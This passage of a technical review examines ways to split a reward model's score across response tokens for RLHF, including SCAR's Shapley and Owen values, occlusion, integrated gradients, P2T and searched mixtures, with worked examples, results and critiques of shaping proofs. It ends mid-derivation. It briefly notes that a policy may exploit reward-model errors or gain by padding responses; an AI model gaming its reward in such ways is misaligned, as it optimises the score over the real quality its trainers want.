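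To remedy this, Dou and colleagues added a training term that increases the reward model's attention to relevant parts of the prompt. Average accuracy on four sets of unfamiliar preference data rose from 58.8% to 60.7%, which suggests that attention affects the score and isn't just correlated with it. A more accurate score would help any redistribution method, but the added attention to the prompt may hurt ABC, which discards the weights on the prompt and could be left with even less weight on the response.

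## Splitting the score by Shapley values

ABC splits the score using the reward model's internals, and every share has the same sign as the whole score. SCAR, from Cao and colleagues, scores the response with parts left out and credits each part according to how the score changes. A part that lowers the score can therefore receive a negative reward, even in a good response.

### The game and the formula

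The method comes from cooperative game theory. A cooperative game has a set of players and a function v that assigns each subset of players, or coalition, the amount they could earn by working together. For the empty coalition, v(∅) = 0. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what all the players earn together. In SCAR, the players are N units of text, such as words or phrases, and v(S) is the reward model's score when only the units in S are present.

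Suppose the units join the response one at a time. Each unit changes the score by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), where S contains the units already there. This change is the unit's marginal contribution, and it depends on the order of joining. The Shapley value of unit i averages it over all N! possible orders:

C_i = Σ_S [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every coalition S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of units in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in S join before i.

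The response "not bad" has only two orders. Its scores are 0 for the empty response, 0 for "not", −2 for "bad" and +1 for "not bad":

| Order of joining | Credit for "not" | Credit for "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = +1 |
| "bad", then "not" | 1 − (−2) = +3 | −2 − 0 = −2 |
| Average | +1.5 | −0.5 |

With α = 1, "not" gets a reward of +1.5 and "bad" gets −0.5, which add up to the score of +1. The first row matches RED's split, because RED uses only the order in which the policy wrote the words. The second row uses the score of "bad" on its own, which RED never uses.

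An equivalent formula shows how the Shapley value divides the 3 points that come from combining the two words. Every coalition has a Harsanyi dividend, the part of its value that the smaller coalitions within it don't account for (He, Shan and Zhou, 2025, *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*). The dividends here are 0 for "not", −2 for "bad" and 1 − 0 − (−2) = 3 for the pair. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its coalition, so each word gets 1.5 of the pair's 3 points, and "bad" also keeps its own −2.

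The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the value of the full coalition minus the value of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two units that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition get the same credit.
- Null player: a unit that never changes the score gets nothing.
- Linearity: if the score is the sum of two other scores, a unit's credit is the sum of its credits under each.

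The entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics attributes these axioms to Shapley, though it combines the null-player condition with efficiency. ABC violates the null-player condition whenever the reward model attends to a token that has no effect on the score. RED violates symmetry because, when two words raise the score only if both are present, it gives all the credit to the second.

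Because Shapley values satisfy efficiency, SCAR is return-equivalent to the terminal reward for every α. Cao and colleagues use this equivalence to prove that the best policy stays the same. As with ABC, this doesn't guarantee that PPO will credit each token correctly.

### Choosing the units

An exact calculation needs a score for each of the 2^N coalitions of N units. If each unit is a single token, a 20-token film review needs about a million scores and a 53-token summary needs about 9 quadrillion.

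Cao and colleagues reduce N by using larger units for longer responses. Very short responses can have one unit per token. For medium-length ones, a parser finds the grammatical structure and groups tokens into phrases, such as noun phrases and verb phrases. For long responses, each sentence is a unit. (The players can also be whole answers: Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ShapE-GRPO*, divide a reward among several candidate suggestions, which is a different problem from crediting the parts of one text.)

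SCAR assigns each unit's credit to its last token. If the phrase "a moving story" receives a credit of +3, "story" gets +3, and "a" and "moving" get zero. Larger units therefore leave a smaller version of the original problem, because PPO still has to divide credit among the tokens within each unit. If the units are sentences and the response has only one, SCAR is identical to the terminal reward.

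### Owen values

Computing Shapley values for even 20 phrases would take a million scores, so SCAR also replaces them with Owen values, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977 for games whose players belong to groups. An Owen value averages a unit's marginal contributions only over orders in which each group's members join consecutively. So when a unit joins, every other group is either completely present or completely absent.

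Suppose there are 16 units in four groups of four. Computing the Shapley values takes 2^16 = 65,536 scores. For the Owen values, each group needs at most 2^3 × 2^4 = 128 scores, because each combination of the other three groups is paired with each combination of the group's own four members. The four groups together need at most 512.

*Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes the calculation as two games. Each group first plays as a single player and receives its Shapley value, then divides that amount among its members. A group's total doesn't depend on how its members split it.

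SCAR uses SHAP, a software package for explaining model predictions, to repeat this grouping at every level of a tree. The response splits into two blocks, each block splits again, and so on down to single units. In a balanced tree of N units, each unit has about log₂N neighbouring blocks between it and the root. Each block can be present or absent, which gives 2^(log₂N) = N combinations per unit and about N² in all. For 53 tokens, that is roughly 2,800 scores, compared with one for the terminal reward.

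Cao and colleagues also give a quadratic cost, but according to SHAP's documentation, this holds only for balanced trees. In a tree that splits off one unit at a time, the deepest unit has N − 1 neighbouring blocks, and the cost is exponential again. Trees based on grammar can be lopsided. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) points out that users can control the cost by capping the number of evaluations. The software then explores fewer of the groups.

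### How the grouping changes the credits

The saving has a price, because different groups can give different credits for the same response. Suppose the policy answers "not bad, fun", and the reward model gives these scores:

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| (none) | 0 |
| not | 0 |
| bad | −2 |
| fun | +2 |
| not, bad | +1 |
| not, fun | −2 |
| bad, fun | 0 |
| not, bad, fun | +3 |

The three words then receive:

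| Word | Shapley value | Owen value, "not bad" grouped | Owen value, "bad, fun" grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.83 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| bad | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| fun | 1.33 | 2 | 1 |

Every column adds up to 3, but the credit for "not" ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. The Shapley value reduces the credit for "fun" because some orders combine it with "not" before adding "bad", and "not fun" scores badly. Grouping "not" with "bad" prevents this, so "fun" keeps its full 2 points. A parser would probably choose that grouping, and here it arguably gives "fun" a more sensible credit than the Shapley value. The other grouping ignores the grammar and halves the credit for "fun".

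If the score were a sum of separate contributions from each word, every grouping would give the Shapley values. The differences come entirely from interactions between words, which are also the reason for using Shapley values.

*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) found the same sensitivity in images. A grid of rectangles can cut through an object or merge it with the background, and the resulting Owen values can be unstable or misleading. Groups that followed the objects' outlines gave more accurate explanations. The corresponding test for text would be to train policies with several different parsers and compare the policies.

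### Results against the terminal reward

Cao and colleagues trained three policies with PPO. For two of them, they reused Chan and colleagues' code: GPT-2 continued film reviews from their first 4 to 8 tokens, and OpenLLaMA-7B answered helpfulness prompts. The third, Pythia-1B, summarized Reddit posts, with a reward model of the same size that agreed with annotators on about 74% of validation pairs. They set α to 1 for the summaries and 0.8 for the other two tasks. The table gives average test scores over five random seeds:

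| Task | Terminal reward | SCAR |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 9.27 ± 0.00 |
| Summaries | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 4.35 ± 0.11 |
| Helpfulness | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 7.31 ± 0.01 |

SCAR scored higher on all three tasks and learned faster. These results don't cover the comparison with uniform splitting and ABC, which the experiments also included. Some of the error ranges are surprisingly small. Five reinforcement learning runs rarely end within 0.01 points of one another, so the ranges may not reflect all the variation between runs.

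In one example, SCAR splits the score of a film review that calls some scenes "disturbing to sit through" but ends by praising "a deeply powerful and moving story". SCAR gives +4.0 to "moving", +2.2 to "powerful", 0 to the end-of-sequence token and negative rewards to some of the opening words. The final full stop gets +0.8, although it expresses no opinion.

Language models also judged the responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 1,000 summaries from each policy and chose SCAR's in 61.2% of cases. On the helpfulness task, GPT-4 Turbo chose SCAR's responses in 56.3% of cases. With 1,000 comparisons, two equally good policies would usually score within about 3 points of 50%, so chance probably doesn't explain either lead for the models tested.

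The judges favored SCAR's summaries much less often than the reward model's scores predict. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2.75 points means annotators would prefer SCAR's summary about 94% of the time, but Gemini preferred it only 61.2% of the time. On the helpfulness task, the gap of 0.38 predicts 59%, close to the judge's 56.3%. The reward model for summaries may be overconfident, or the policy may have learned to exploit its mistakes.

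Cao and colleagues argue that SCAR's gains are genuine because it earned more reward than ordinary PPO at the same KL divergence from the reference model. However, they report this comparison for film reviews and not for summaries, where the mismatch with the judge is largest.

### The cost of scoring so many versions

On the summarization task, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens as units and 7 with phrases. The two versions had similar learning curves, so using tokens brought no visible benefit. But token-level training took too much compute to repeat, so the comparison rests on one run of each.

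Cao and colleagues also plotted reward against GPU hours, again with one run per method. SCAR with phrases reached higher rewards than the other methods in the same computing time, so faster learning made up for the extra scoring. SCAR with tokens fell behind ABC. The policy and reward model each had only about a billion parameters. With a larger reward model, every extra score would take more compute, whereas ABC and RED would still need only one pass per response.

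Other methods limit the number of scores in different ways. *TextGenSHAP* (2023), which explains answers based on long documents, randomly samples orders from a hierarchy of paragraphs, sentences and words. It also describes an earlier method that allows only coalitions of neighbouring words.

### Scoring text with gaps

To score a coalition, SCAR keeps the present units in their original places and fills the other positions with blank spaces. Deleting the missing units instead can leave a fluent sentence with a different meaning. For example, deleting "not" turns "The film is not bad" into "The film is bad". A blank shows that something is missing, but annotators never compared text with such blanks.

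SCAR scores partial responses, usually many more of them than RED does. Most of SCAR's coalitions have gaps in the middle, whereas RED's prefixes are ordinary text up to the point where they stop. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Shuyuan Zhang, 2025) criticises earlier methods because they score partial responses, which lie outside the reward model's training data, but it presents SCAR, which Zhang co-authored, as a solution to this problem.

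Some of the resulting errors cancel. Suppose the reward model deducts points for gaps, and the deduction depends only on how many units are missing. By linearity, the deduction changes each unit's credit by the Shapley value of the deduction for that unit, and by symmetry this change is the same for every unit. If the full and empty responses carry no deduction, the changes add up to zero, so each is zero. For example, taking 1 point off the scores of both "not" alone and "bad" alone leaves their credits at +1.5 and −0.5.

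An error that depends on which units are missing doesn't cancel. If the reward model scores "not" by itself 1 point lower because it sounds unfinished, the credits become +1 and 0. The word "bad" gains half a point for completing the phrase, regardless of its effect on the meaning. On real text, this could reward words such as "the" and "to" for making a sentence grammatical.

### The score of an empty response

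SCAR sets v(∅) to zero, but a reward model could give a blank response any score. If that score were −2 and the calculation used it, the credits for "not" and "bad" would be +2.5 and +0.5, for a total of 3. Setting the empty score to zero subtracts 1 from each credit, so the total is 1 and "bad" gets −0.5. The negative reward for "bad" therefore depends partly on where the reward model's scale has its zero.

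The choice can also affect the best policy. In Zhou and colleagues' version of the efficiency condition, the credits add up to the model's output minus its output for the blank input. If an implementation uses the reward model's actual score for a blank response, the return becomes R(x,y) minus that score. Subtracting the score wouldn't change the best policy if it depended only on the prompt, but it can also vary with the response's length, because a longer response has more blanks.

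If each blank lowered the empty response's score by 0.02, every token would in effect earn a bonus of 0.02, and the policy could again gain by padding its responses. SCAR defines v(∅) as zero, which prevents this as long as the code also sets it to zero.

### Rewards that check only the final answer

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that SCAR may not suit rule-based rewards, such as a program that checks answers to mathematics problems. If the program checks only for the right number at the end, a coalition scores 1 if it includes that number and 0 otherwise. Every reasoning step is then a null player, and all the credit goes to the answer, just as with the terminal reward. *SSVPO* adapts Shapley values to this setting by reordering the reasoning steps and measuring each step's marginal contribution.

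### Resampling the missing text

Cao and colleagues say that the ideal way to score a coalition is to keep the units in S fixed, have the current policy rewrite the rest, and define v(S) as the average score of the resulting responses. The reward model then scores only complete responses. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) uses a similar definition to explain text classifiers. It averages the classifier's output over the possible texts that contain the chosen words. *SAVOIR*, a method for training conversational agents, combines Shapley values with an estimate of the future outcomes that each utterance makes possible.

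Resampling the missing tokens would be slow. With 400 coalitions and ten samples for each, splitting the score of one response would require 4,000 samples. A language model also generates text from left to right, so it can't easily fill an early gap to fit the words after it.

Even with unlimited computing power, the Shapley average might not be the best training reward. Take the policy from the discussion of RED, whose average score is −0.8 at the start and 0.4 after "not". If "bad" is fixed as the second word, the only possible response is "not bad", which scores 1. Resampling gives:

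| Order of joining | Credit for "not" | Credit for "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| "bad", then "not" | 0 | +1.8 |
| Average | +0.6 | +1.2 |

Both words now have positive credits, whereas with blanks the credit for "bad" was negative. The first row contains the true advantages under this policy, which are also RUDDER's optimal rewards. Averaging it with the second row moves the credits away from these advantages, because once "bad" is fixed in second place, "not" is certain and gets no credit. The first row alone would be more accurate for training a policy that writes from left to right. It would also take less computation, since it needs only one average per prefix and never requires filling a gap before a fixed word.

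## Splitting the score by gradients and by removing tokens

SCAR takes a lot of compute because it scores each response many times, with different combinations of parts missing. It takes less compute to measure or estimate how much the score would change if only one token were removed. Occlusion measures this change directly by removing the token and scoring the response again. Gradient times input estimates the change from the slope of the score, and integrated gradients averages that slope over a range of inputs.

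### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces token t with a neutral one, such as a blank, and credits the token with the drop in the score:

I_t = R(x,y) − R(x, y with token t replaced)

Replacing each token in turn takes T extra passes through the reward model for a response of T tokens. Suppose the model gives "not bad" a score of 1. Replacing "not" leaves "bad", which scores −2, so "not" gets 1 − (−2) = 3. Replacing "bad" leaves "not", which scores 0, so "bad" gets 1 − 0 = 1.

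These credits add up to 4, but the score is 1. The 3 points that come from combining the words are lost when either word is removed, so occlusion counts them twice. Rescaling can correct the total. Here, dividing by 4 gives rewards of 0.75 and 0.25. But suppose "great, superb" scores 2 and each word alone also scores 2. Removing either word doesn't change the score, so both get zero credit, and no multiplier can turn zero into 2. Rescaling can also reverse the signs of the credits. If they are 1 and −2 and the score is 1, the multiplier has to be −1.

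SCAR also uses the change in score from removing one word from the full response. This change equals the word's contribution when it is added last, and SCAR averages it with the word's contributions when it is added earlier.

### Gradient times input

A reward model represents each token as an embedding, a vector of numbers that enters its first layer. The gradient of the score with respect to token t's embedding, written ∇_t R, measures how fast the score changes with each of these numbers. If that slope stayed constant, replacing the embedding e_t with a neutral embedding e_0 would change the score by the slope times the distance. The estimate is therefore

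I_t ≈ ∇_t R · (e_t − e_0)

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results. The simplest choice, e_0 = 0, gives the gradient times the input. One forward pass through the reward model and one backward pass yield the estimates for every token, however long the response.

To work this out for "not bad", we need scores for words that are only partly present. Let a stand for "not" and b for "bad", with each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The formula

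F(a,b) = −2b + 3ab

gives the right score for all four combinations. Its slope is 3b in the direction of a, and −2 + 3a in the direction of b. At the full response, where a = b = 1, the slopes are 3 and 1, the same as the occlusion credits. The match is exact because F follows a straight line when only one variable moves. A real reward model's score curves, so the estimate can be far from the true change.

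Gradients avoid two of ABC's limitations, since they take every layer of the reward model into account and can be negative. They still require the policy and the reward model to split text into the same tokens.

The method also works on a language model that acts as a judge. In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a frozen copy of the initial policy give a true-or-false verdict on whether each response met a criterion. They multiplied each token's embedding by the gradient of the verdict's log-probability, then used a softmax to turn the results into shares of the reward for meeting the criterion. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way had an average test score of 44.5, compared with 39.5 with ordinary GRPO. The method matched GRPO's performance in 1.7 to 1.9 times fewer training steps.

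### Integrated gradients

The gradient at the finished response describes only what happens near that response. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging it along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one. Let E be the embeddings of the response, and E′ those of the baseline, with e′_t at position t. The credit for token t is

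IG_t = (e_t − e′_t) · ∫₀¹ ∇_t R(E′ + u(E − E′)) du

As u goes from 0 to 1, the whole response moves from the baseline to its actual form. In the example, a and b both equal u along this line. The slope for "not" is 3u, which averages 1.5, and the slope for "bad" is −2 + 3u, which averages −0.5. The credits are therefore 1.5 for "not" and −0.5 for "bad", which add up to the score.

This follows from completeness, the property that

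Σ_t IG_t = R(E) − R(E′)

Adding up the slope along a path gives the total change between its ends, so completeness holds for any smooth path. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. In reinforcement learning, it also makes the return equal to the response's score minus the baseline's, so the credits leave the best policy unchanged if the baseline's score depends only on the prompt.

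Other paths split the score differently. A path that adds "not" and then "bad" gives 0 to "not" and +1 to "bad", as RED does. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal credit to inputs with the same role and the same values.

The credits in the example equal the Shapley values because F is a sum of products, and the straight path divides each product equally among its factors. For other functions the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs. When the inputs are 1 and 3 and both baselines are zero, the first input is smaller along the whole path, so integrated gradients gives it the full credit of 1, whereas the Shapley value gives each input 0.5. They consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

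In practice, a sum over evenly spaced points approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Each point takes a forward and a backward pass. For a 53-token summary, this is still well below the roughly 2,800 scores that SCAR computes, and the number of points doesn't have to grow with the number of tokens. Any error in the total would change the return, but a training algorithm could correct it at the last token, as RUDDER does.

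### Saturation, baselines and noise

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to handle saturation. Suppose a function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives no credit, even though the input raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients instead multiplies the input by the average slope between 0 and 2, which is 0.5, and so gives a credit of 1.

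The response "great, superb" saturates the score, since either word is enough for the full 2 points. Suppose the score is 2 times the smaller of a + b and 1, where a and b measure how present each word is, from 0 to 1. The slope at the full response is then zero for both words, so gradient times input gives each word 0 points, as occlusion does. Integrated gradients gives each word 1 point, because the score rises along the straight line from the baseline to the full response until both words are half present. A long response that makes its point several times could also saturate the score.

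A judge's verdict can also saturate when the judge is confident, because the log-probability of the verdict flattens as the probability approaches 1. At 99.9%, its gradient is a thousandth of the gradient of the underlying log-odds. All the token attributions then shrink towards zero, so a softmax with a fixed temperature would divide the credit almost equally among the tokens for the judge's clearest verdicts. An ordinary reward model's score comes from a linear layer, so it doesn't flatten at the output in this way, though it can still saturate in earlier layers.

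Each of these methods also has to define what it means for a token to be absent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. For text they use all-zero embeddings, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. They acknowledge that this isn't a valid input, because no token has such an embedding. The points between the baseline and the response aren't tokens either, and, as with RED's prefixes, the reward model was never trained to score them.

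As with SCAR's blanks, the baseline's score can vary with the response's length. This could reward padding unless the training algorithm adds the baseline's score back to the total.

Gradients vary greatly from token to token. *GRAIL* (2026) weights tokens by gradients of the policy's own loss on the correct answer and reports a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few tokens have very large values. It takes logarithms and clips the resulting weights so that no single token dominates the update.

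### P2T: splitting the score of a reasoning step

P2T, short for Process-to-Token, comes from Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*. It uses a process reward model, a network that judges each step of a solution to a reasoning problem. P2T therefore divides the score of one step, not the score R(x,y) that an ordinary reward model gives to a whole response. The calculation has four stages:

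1. The process reward model reads the solution up to the end of step s and gives that step a score, R_s. A correct step should score above zero and a faulty one below.
2. The algorithm estimates each token's influence on R_s with the gradient formula I_t ≈ ∇_t R_s · (e_t − e_0), where e_0 is the embedding of the padding token.
3. It divides the absolute value of each influence by the sum over the step. This gives weights w_t that add up to 1 within the step.
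4. Token t receives R_s + ηw_t R_s, where η sets the strength of the redistribution and is normally 0.5.

GRPO adds this reward to the advantage computed from whether the final answer is correct. A solution with 20 steps has 20 scores, and the exact formula needs a separate gradient for each. Wu and colleagues say the method needs only a single forward and backward pass, but one backward pass on the sum of the scores would also include a token's influence on later steps.

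Suppose a correct step has 50 tokens and a score of 0.8. P2T gives every token 0.8 and divides a further 0.4 among them according to influence. A token with an average share gets 0.808, and one with 20% of the influence gets 0.88. The step reward thus acts as a baseline, which Wu and colleagues keep because the gradient estimates are noisy. The baseline limits the damage from a wrong estimate, but it also keeps the differences between most tokens very small.

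The rewards in a step of n tokens add up to (n + η)R_s, so P2T doesn't satisfy return equivalence. It also uses scores from a second model. The best policy can change as a result, and any improvement may come partly from a better objective.

### Results of P2T

The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with P2T |
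|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3% | 48.0% | 53.8% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.8% | 26.4% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.8% | 50.4% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 63.3% | 66.7% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, not thinking | 40.0% | 47.8% | 53.0% |

P2T improved on GRPO in every row and on every benchmark. For the first model, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% to 40.3%. In a separate run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, P2T matched GRPO's best accuracy on AIME 2025 in one-quarter to one-third as many steps.

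Plain GRPO never used the process reward model, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of splitting the score. Wu and colleagues tested this effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by giving every token its step's full score, without redistribution. Average accuracy rose from 48.0% to 50.6%, and redistribution raised it to 53.8%, so a little more than half of the total gain came from differences between tokens within a step. This test is close to a comparison with uniform splitting, because equal weights would only add the same small amount to every token in a step.

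A gain of 3.2 points is surprisingly large for such small differences in reward. Wu and colleagues varied η from 0.25 to 1 and found averages between 53.2% and 53.8%, so the gain is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of η. But they don't report error ranges, so it is hard to tell how much the averages would change if the models were trained again.

The quality of the process reward model mattered about as much as how the score was split. With three different process reward models, the averages were 53.8%, 52.4% and 50.0%.

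### Whether to keep the sign

Taking absolute values has an odd consequence. If a token lowers the score of a correct step, P2T gives it a larger reward than a token with no influence at all. Wu and colleagues also tried a signed version, which pays

R_s + η · sign(I_t) · w_t · |R_s|

The signed version adds a bonus for tokens that raised the step's score and subtracts one for tokens that lowered it. Its average accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 53.8% for the version with absolute values. Wu and colleagues suggest that the positive and negative terms don't balance. In the signed version, the extra reward for a step can total anywhere from −η|R_s| to +η|R_s|, so two steps of equal length and score can receive different totals. The 1.2-point gap could also be due to chance.

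*Grad2Reward* gives some evidence that keeping the gradient's sign helps. On HealthBench, gradient times embedding scored 44.5, while two measures of the gradient's size scored 38.7 and 38.0. However, one of the size measures scored slightly higher on one of the other three benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that even the size measures beat GRPO, but the GRPO row in their table of these variants repeats the untrained model's scores. Compared with the GRPO scores in their main results, each size measure did better on two benchmarks and worse on two.

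### What to compare a token with

The choice of neutral token made a larger difference to P2T than the sign:

| Embedding used for the neutral token | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8% |
| Average of the vocabulary | 52.5% |
| All zeros | 51.4% |
| Token that ends a response | 50.3% |

Only the padding token and the end token are real inputs. Wu and colleagues explain that the padding token carries little meaning inside a solution because it almost never appears there, whereas the end token suggests that the response is complete, which affects the model's judgment. Using the end token gave a slightly worse result than no redistribution.

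An independent test suggests that P2T's gains depend on the setting. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied P2T to general instructions, with a reward model that scores whole responses. Training a 14-billion-parameter policy with P2T gave results little different from plain GRPO. The average reward was 10.96 with P2T and 10.87 without it. The win rate on AlpacaEval was 36.4% with P2T and 37.4% without it. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, it was 29.7% with P2T and 28.5% without it.

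The formula would predict this result if they treated the whole response as one step and kept η at 0.5. In a 500-token response, the average token's share would then change its reward by only 0.1% of the score, and the rest of the reward would be the same for every token. The comparison also comes from the developers of a competing method, who tested P2T outside the setting Wu and colleagues designed it for.

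Hu and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a token's importance to the reward model differs from the benefit of making that token more likely. When training raises one token's probability, the probabilities of its alternatives must fall. They therefore compare a token with the policy's average embedding at that position, which represents what the policy would otherwise write.

In the earlier example, the policy writes "bad" 80% of the time after "not" and "good" otherwise. The word "bad" gets 1 − 0 = 1 when compared with a blank, but 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, its true advantage, when compared with the policy's usual choice. The second comparison gives the true advantage only for the last word. For any earlier word, it keeps the later text fixed, even though the policy would have continued differently after another choice.

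### Searching for the best mixture

Since different attribution methods give different credits, one could also combine them and let training results decide how much weight each deserves. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, combined three sources of token credit: SHAP, the reward model's attention as in ABC, and LIME. LIME scores versions of the response with different tokens masked, then fits the formula

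score ≈ φ_0 + Σ_t φ_t z_t

where z_t is 1 if token t is present and 0 if it isn't. The fitted coefficient φ_t is the token's credit.

A softmax turns each set of credits into positive shares that add up to 1. Each token's reward is the score multiplied by a weighted average of the token's shares. The average also includes the terminal reward, with its own weight. The weights add up to 1, so the return stays equal to R(x,y). Koo and colleagues base their own proof on potential-based shaping, but the potential they define for a prefix uses credits that depend on later tokens.

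The softmax keeps the total correct but distorts the credits. For "not bad", it turns the Shapley values of 1.5 and −0.5 into shares of 0.88 and 0.12, so "bad" no longer has a negative reward. If the score is negative, the order of the credits reverses. Suppose a response scores −2, with credits of +1 for a good word and −3 for a bad one. The shares are 0.98 and 0.02, so the good word receives −1.96 and the bad one −0.04.

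An outer search then chooses the weights over 25 trials. Each trial trains the policy with PPO on 80 responses using one set of weights, then measures the average score on validation prompts. The first five trials spread the weights evenly over the possible range. For each later trial, a Gaussian process, a statistical model fitted to the results so far, predicts how well untried weights would do and how uncertain each prediction is, and the search tests the weights with the largest expected improvement. After the last trial, the algorithm trains a new policy with the best weights found.

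To save computation, each trial continues from the best policy found so far. A later trial can therefore score higher because its policy has had more training, even if its weights are no better.

The next table gives average test scores and AlpacaEval win rates against the supervised model, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. One policy trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data and the other on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions. The rows without a search use a fixed weight of 0.8 on the token credits.

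| Method | Helpfulness: score | Helpfulness: wins | UltraFeedback: score | UltraFeedback: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.6% |
| Attention | 6.24 | 51.4% | 4.42 | 61.4% |
| SHAP | 5.91 | 54.0% | 4.46 | 53.8% |
| LIME | 5.86 | 54.4% | 4.46 | 59.2% |
| SHAP and LIME, with search | 6.58 | 56.3% | 4.51 | 64.8% |
| All three, with search | 5.74 | 51.0% | 4.44 | 59.6% |

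Without a search, SHAP and LIME scored no higher than the terminal reward on the helpfulness data, though they won more comparisons. Searching for a mixture of the two gave the best test scores on both datasets. Adding attention to the mixture made the results worse, even though the search could have given attention a weight of zero. Koo and colleagues take this as a sign that 25 trials were too few. They ran the search on six combinations, so the best result may be partly due to chance.

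SHAP accounts for much of the computation. Koo and colleagues put the upper limit at k² reward-model passes for a text of k tokens, or 16,384 for 128 tokens. They reach this figure by using Owen values, which they say equal the Shapley values. The example "not bad, fun" shows that this isn't generally true. The search adds less computation because the whole procedure goes through the training data at most twice. Cao and colleagues point out that SCAR doesn't need this search.

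## Why credit computed from the finished response can mislead PPO

Chan and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both argue that their methods leave the best policy unchanged because they are forms of potential-based shaping. The conclusion is correct for SCAR and for ABC's mixture with the terminal reward, since neither changes the return of any response, but the shaping argument fails for both methods. This matters because PPO evaluates each token using the rewards still to come. Shaping with a valid potential preserves the ranking of next tokens by those rewards, while keeping each response's return the same does not guarantee it.

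### The proof for ABC

In the notation used here, the potential that Chan and colleagues propose for a prefix is

Φ(s_t) = R(x,y) · (w_1 + … + w_{t−1})

which is the score multiplied by the attention weight on the tokens written so far. Adding token t raises this by w_t R(x,y), exactly the token's share. But a potential has to depend on the prefix alone, whereas the score and the weights come from the finished response. Take the earlier example in which "not" has a weight of 0.3. The prefix "not" has a potential of 0.3 if the policy goes on to write "bad" and −0.6 if it goes on to write "good".

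The paper defines the final score as the score of the response that the policy would produce from the current prefix. This response is unique if the policy always picks its most probable token, and Chan and colleagues suggest taking expectations if it samples. Either definition makes Φ a function of the prefix for a given policy, but its differences no longer match ABC's rewards. Suppose the policy writes "bad" after "not" 80% of the time and "good" otherwise, with the same attention weights either way. The expected potential of "not" is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (−0.6) = 0.12. The potential of a finished response is its score, so the two choices compare as follows:

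| Token after "not" | ABC reward | Change in expected potential |
|---|---|---|
| bad | 0.7 | 0.88 |
| good | −1.4 | −2.12 |

The scores of the two responses differ by 3 points, and so do the changes in potential. ABC's rewards differ by only 2.1 points because it assigns the remaining 0.9 to "not", which the policy has already written.

The proof also covers only the first version of ABC, which adds the shares to the terminal reward. That version doubles the return because its potential ends at R(x,y) instead of zero. Return equivalence is the sound argument for the mixture.

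### The proof for SCAR

Let C_t be the credit that SCAR gives to token t. Starting from the terminal reward, SCAR adds αC_t to each token's reward and subtracts αR(x,y) from the last token's. Cao and colleagues write that they need to show these changes are differences of a potential, but they never define one. Instead, they use the efficiency of Shapley values to show that the changes sum to zero over the response.

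This proves return equivalence, but it doesn't prove that SCAR is potential-based shaping, although the paper's conclusion describes it that way. Using the running total of the credits as a potential wouldn't help, because a Shapley value depends on the whole response.

SCAR and ABC's mixture do have the form that Forbes and colleagues studied, with bonuses along the way and a deduction at the last step. Their proof shows why the bonuses have to be future-agnostic. At token t, the added rewards still to come, including the final deduction, amount to

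−α(C_1 + … + C_{t−1})

If the choice of token t can't change the earlier credits, this amount is the same for every choice. With ABC or SCAR, the choice can change the earlier credits, so the theorem doesn't apply.

The theorem's failure is consistent with return equivalence because the two results use different definitions of the best policy. Forbes and colleagues define it by the rewards still to come at each step, while the proof for SCAR compares whole responses. Both definitions pick the same policy when every reward depends only on the past, but they can pick different ones when credit is computed from the whole response.

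### Where PPO leaves out earlier rewards

PPO is a policy gradient method, so its update starts from the gradient of the expected return. One exact formula for that gradient multiplies every token's term by the return of the whole response:

Σ_t E[∇ log π_θ(y_t | s_t) · (r_1 + … + r_T)]

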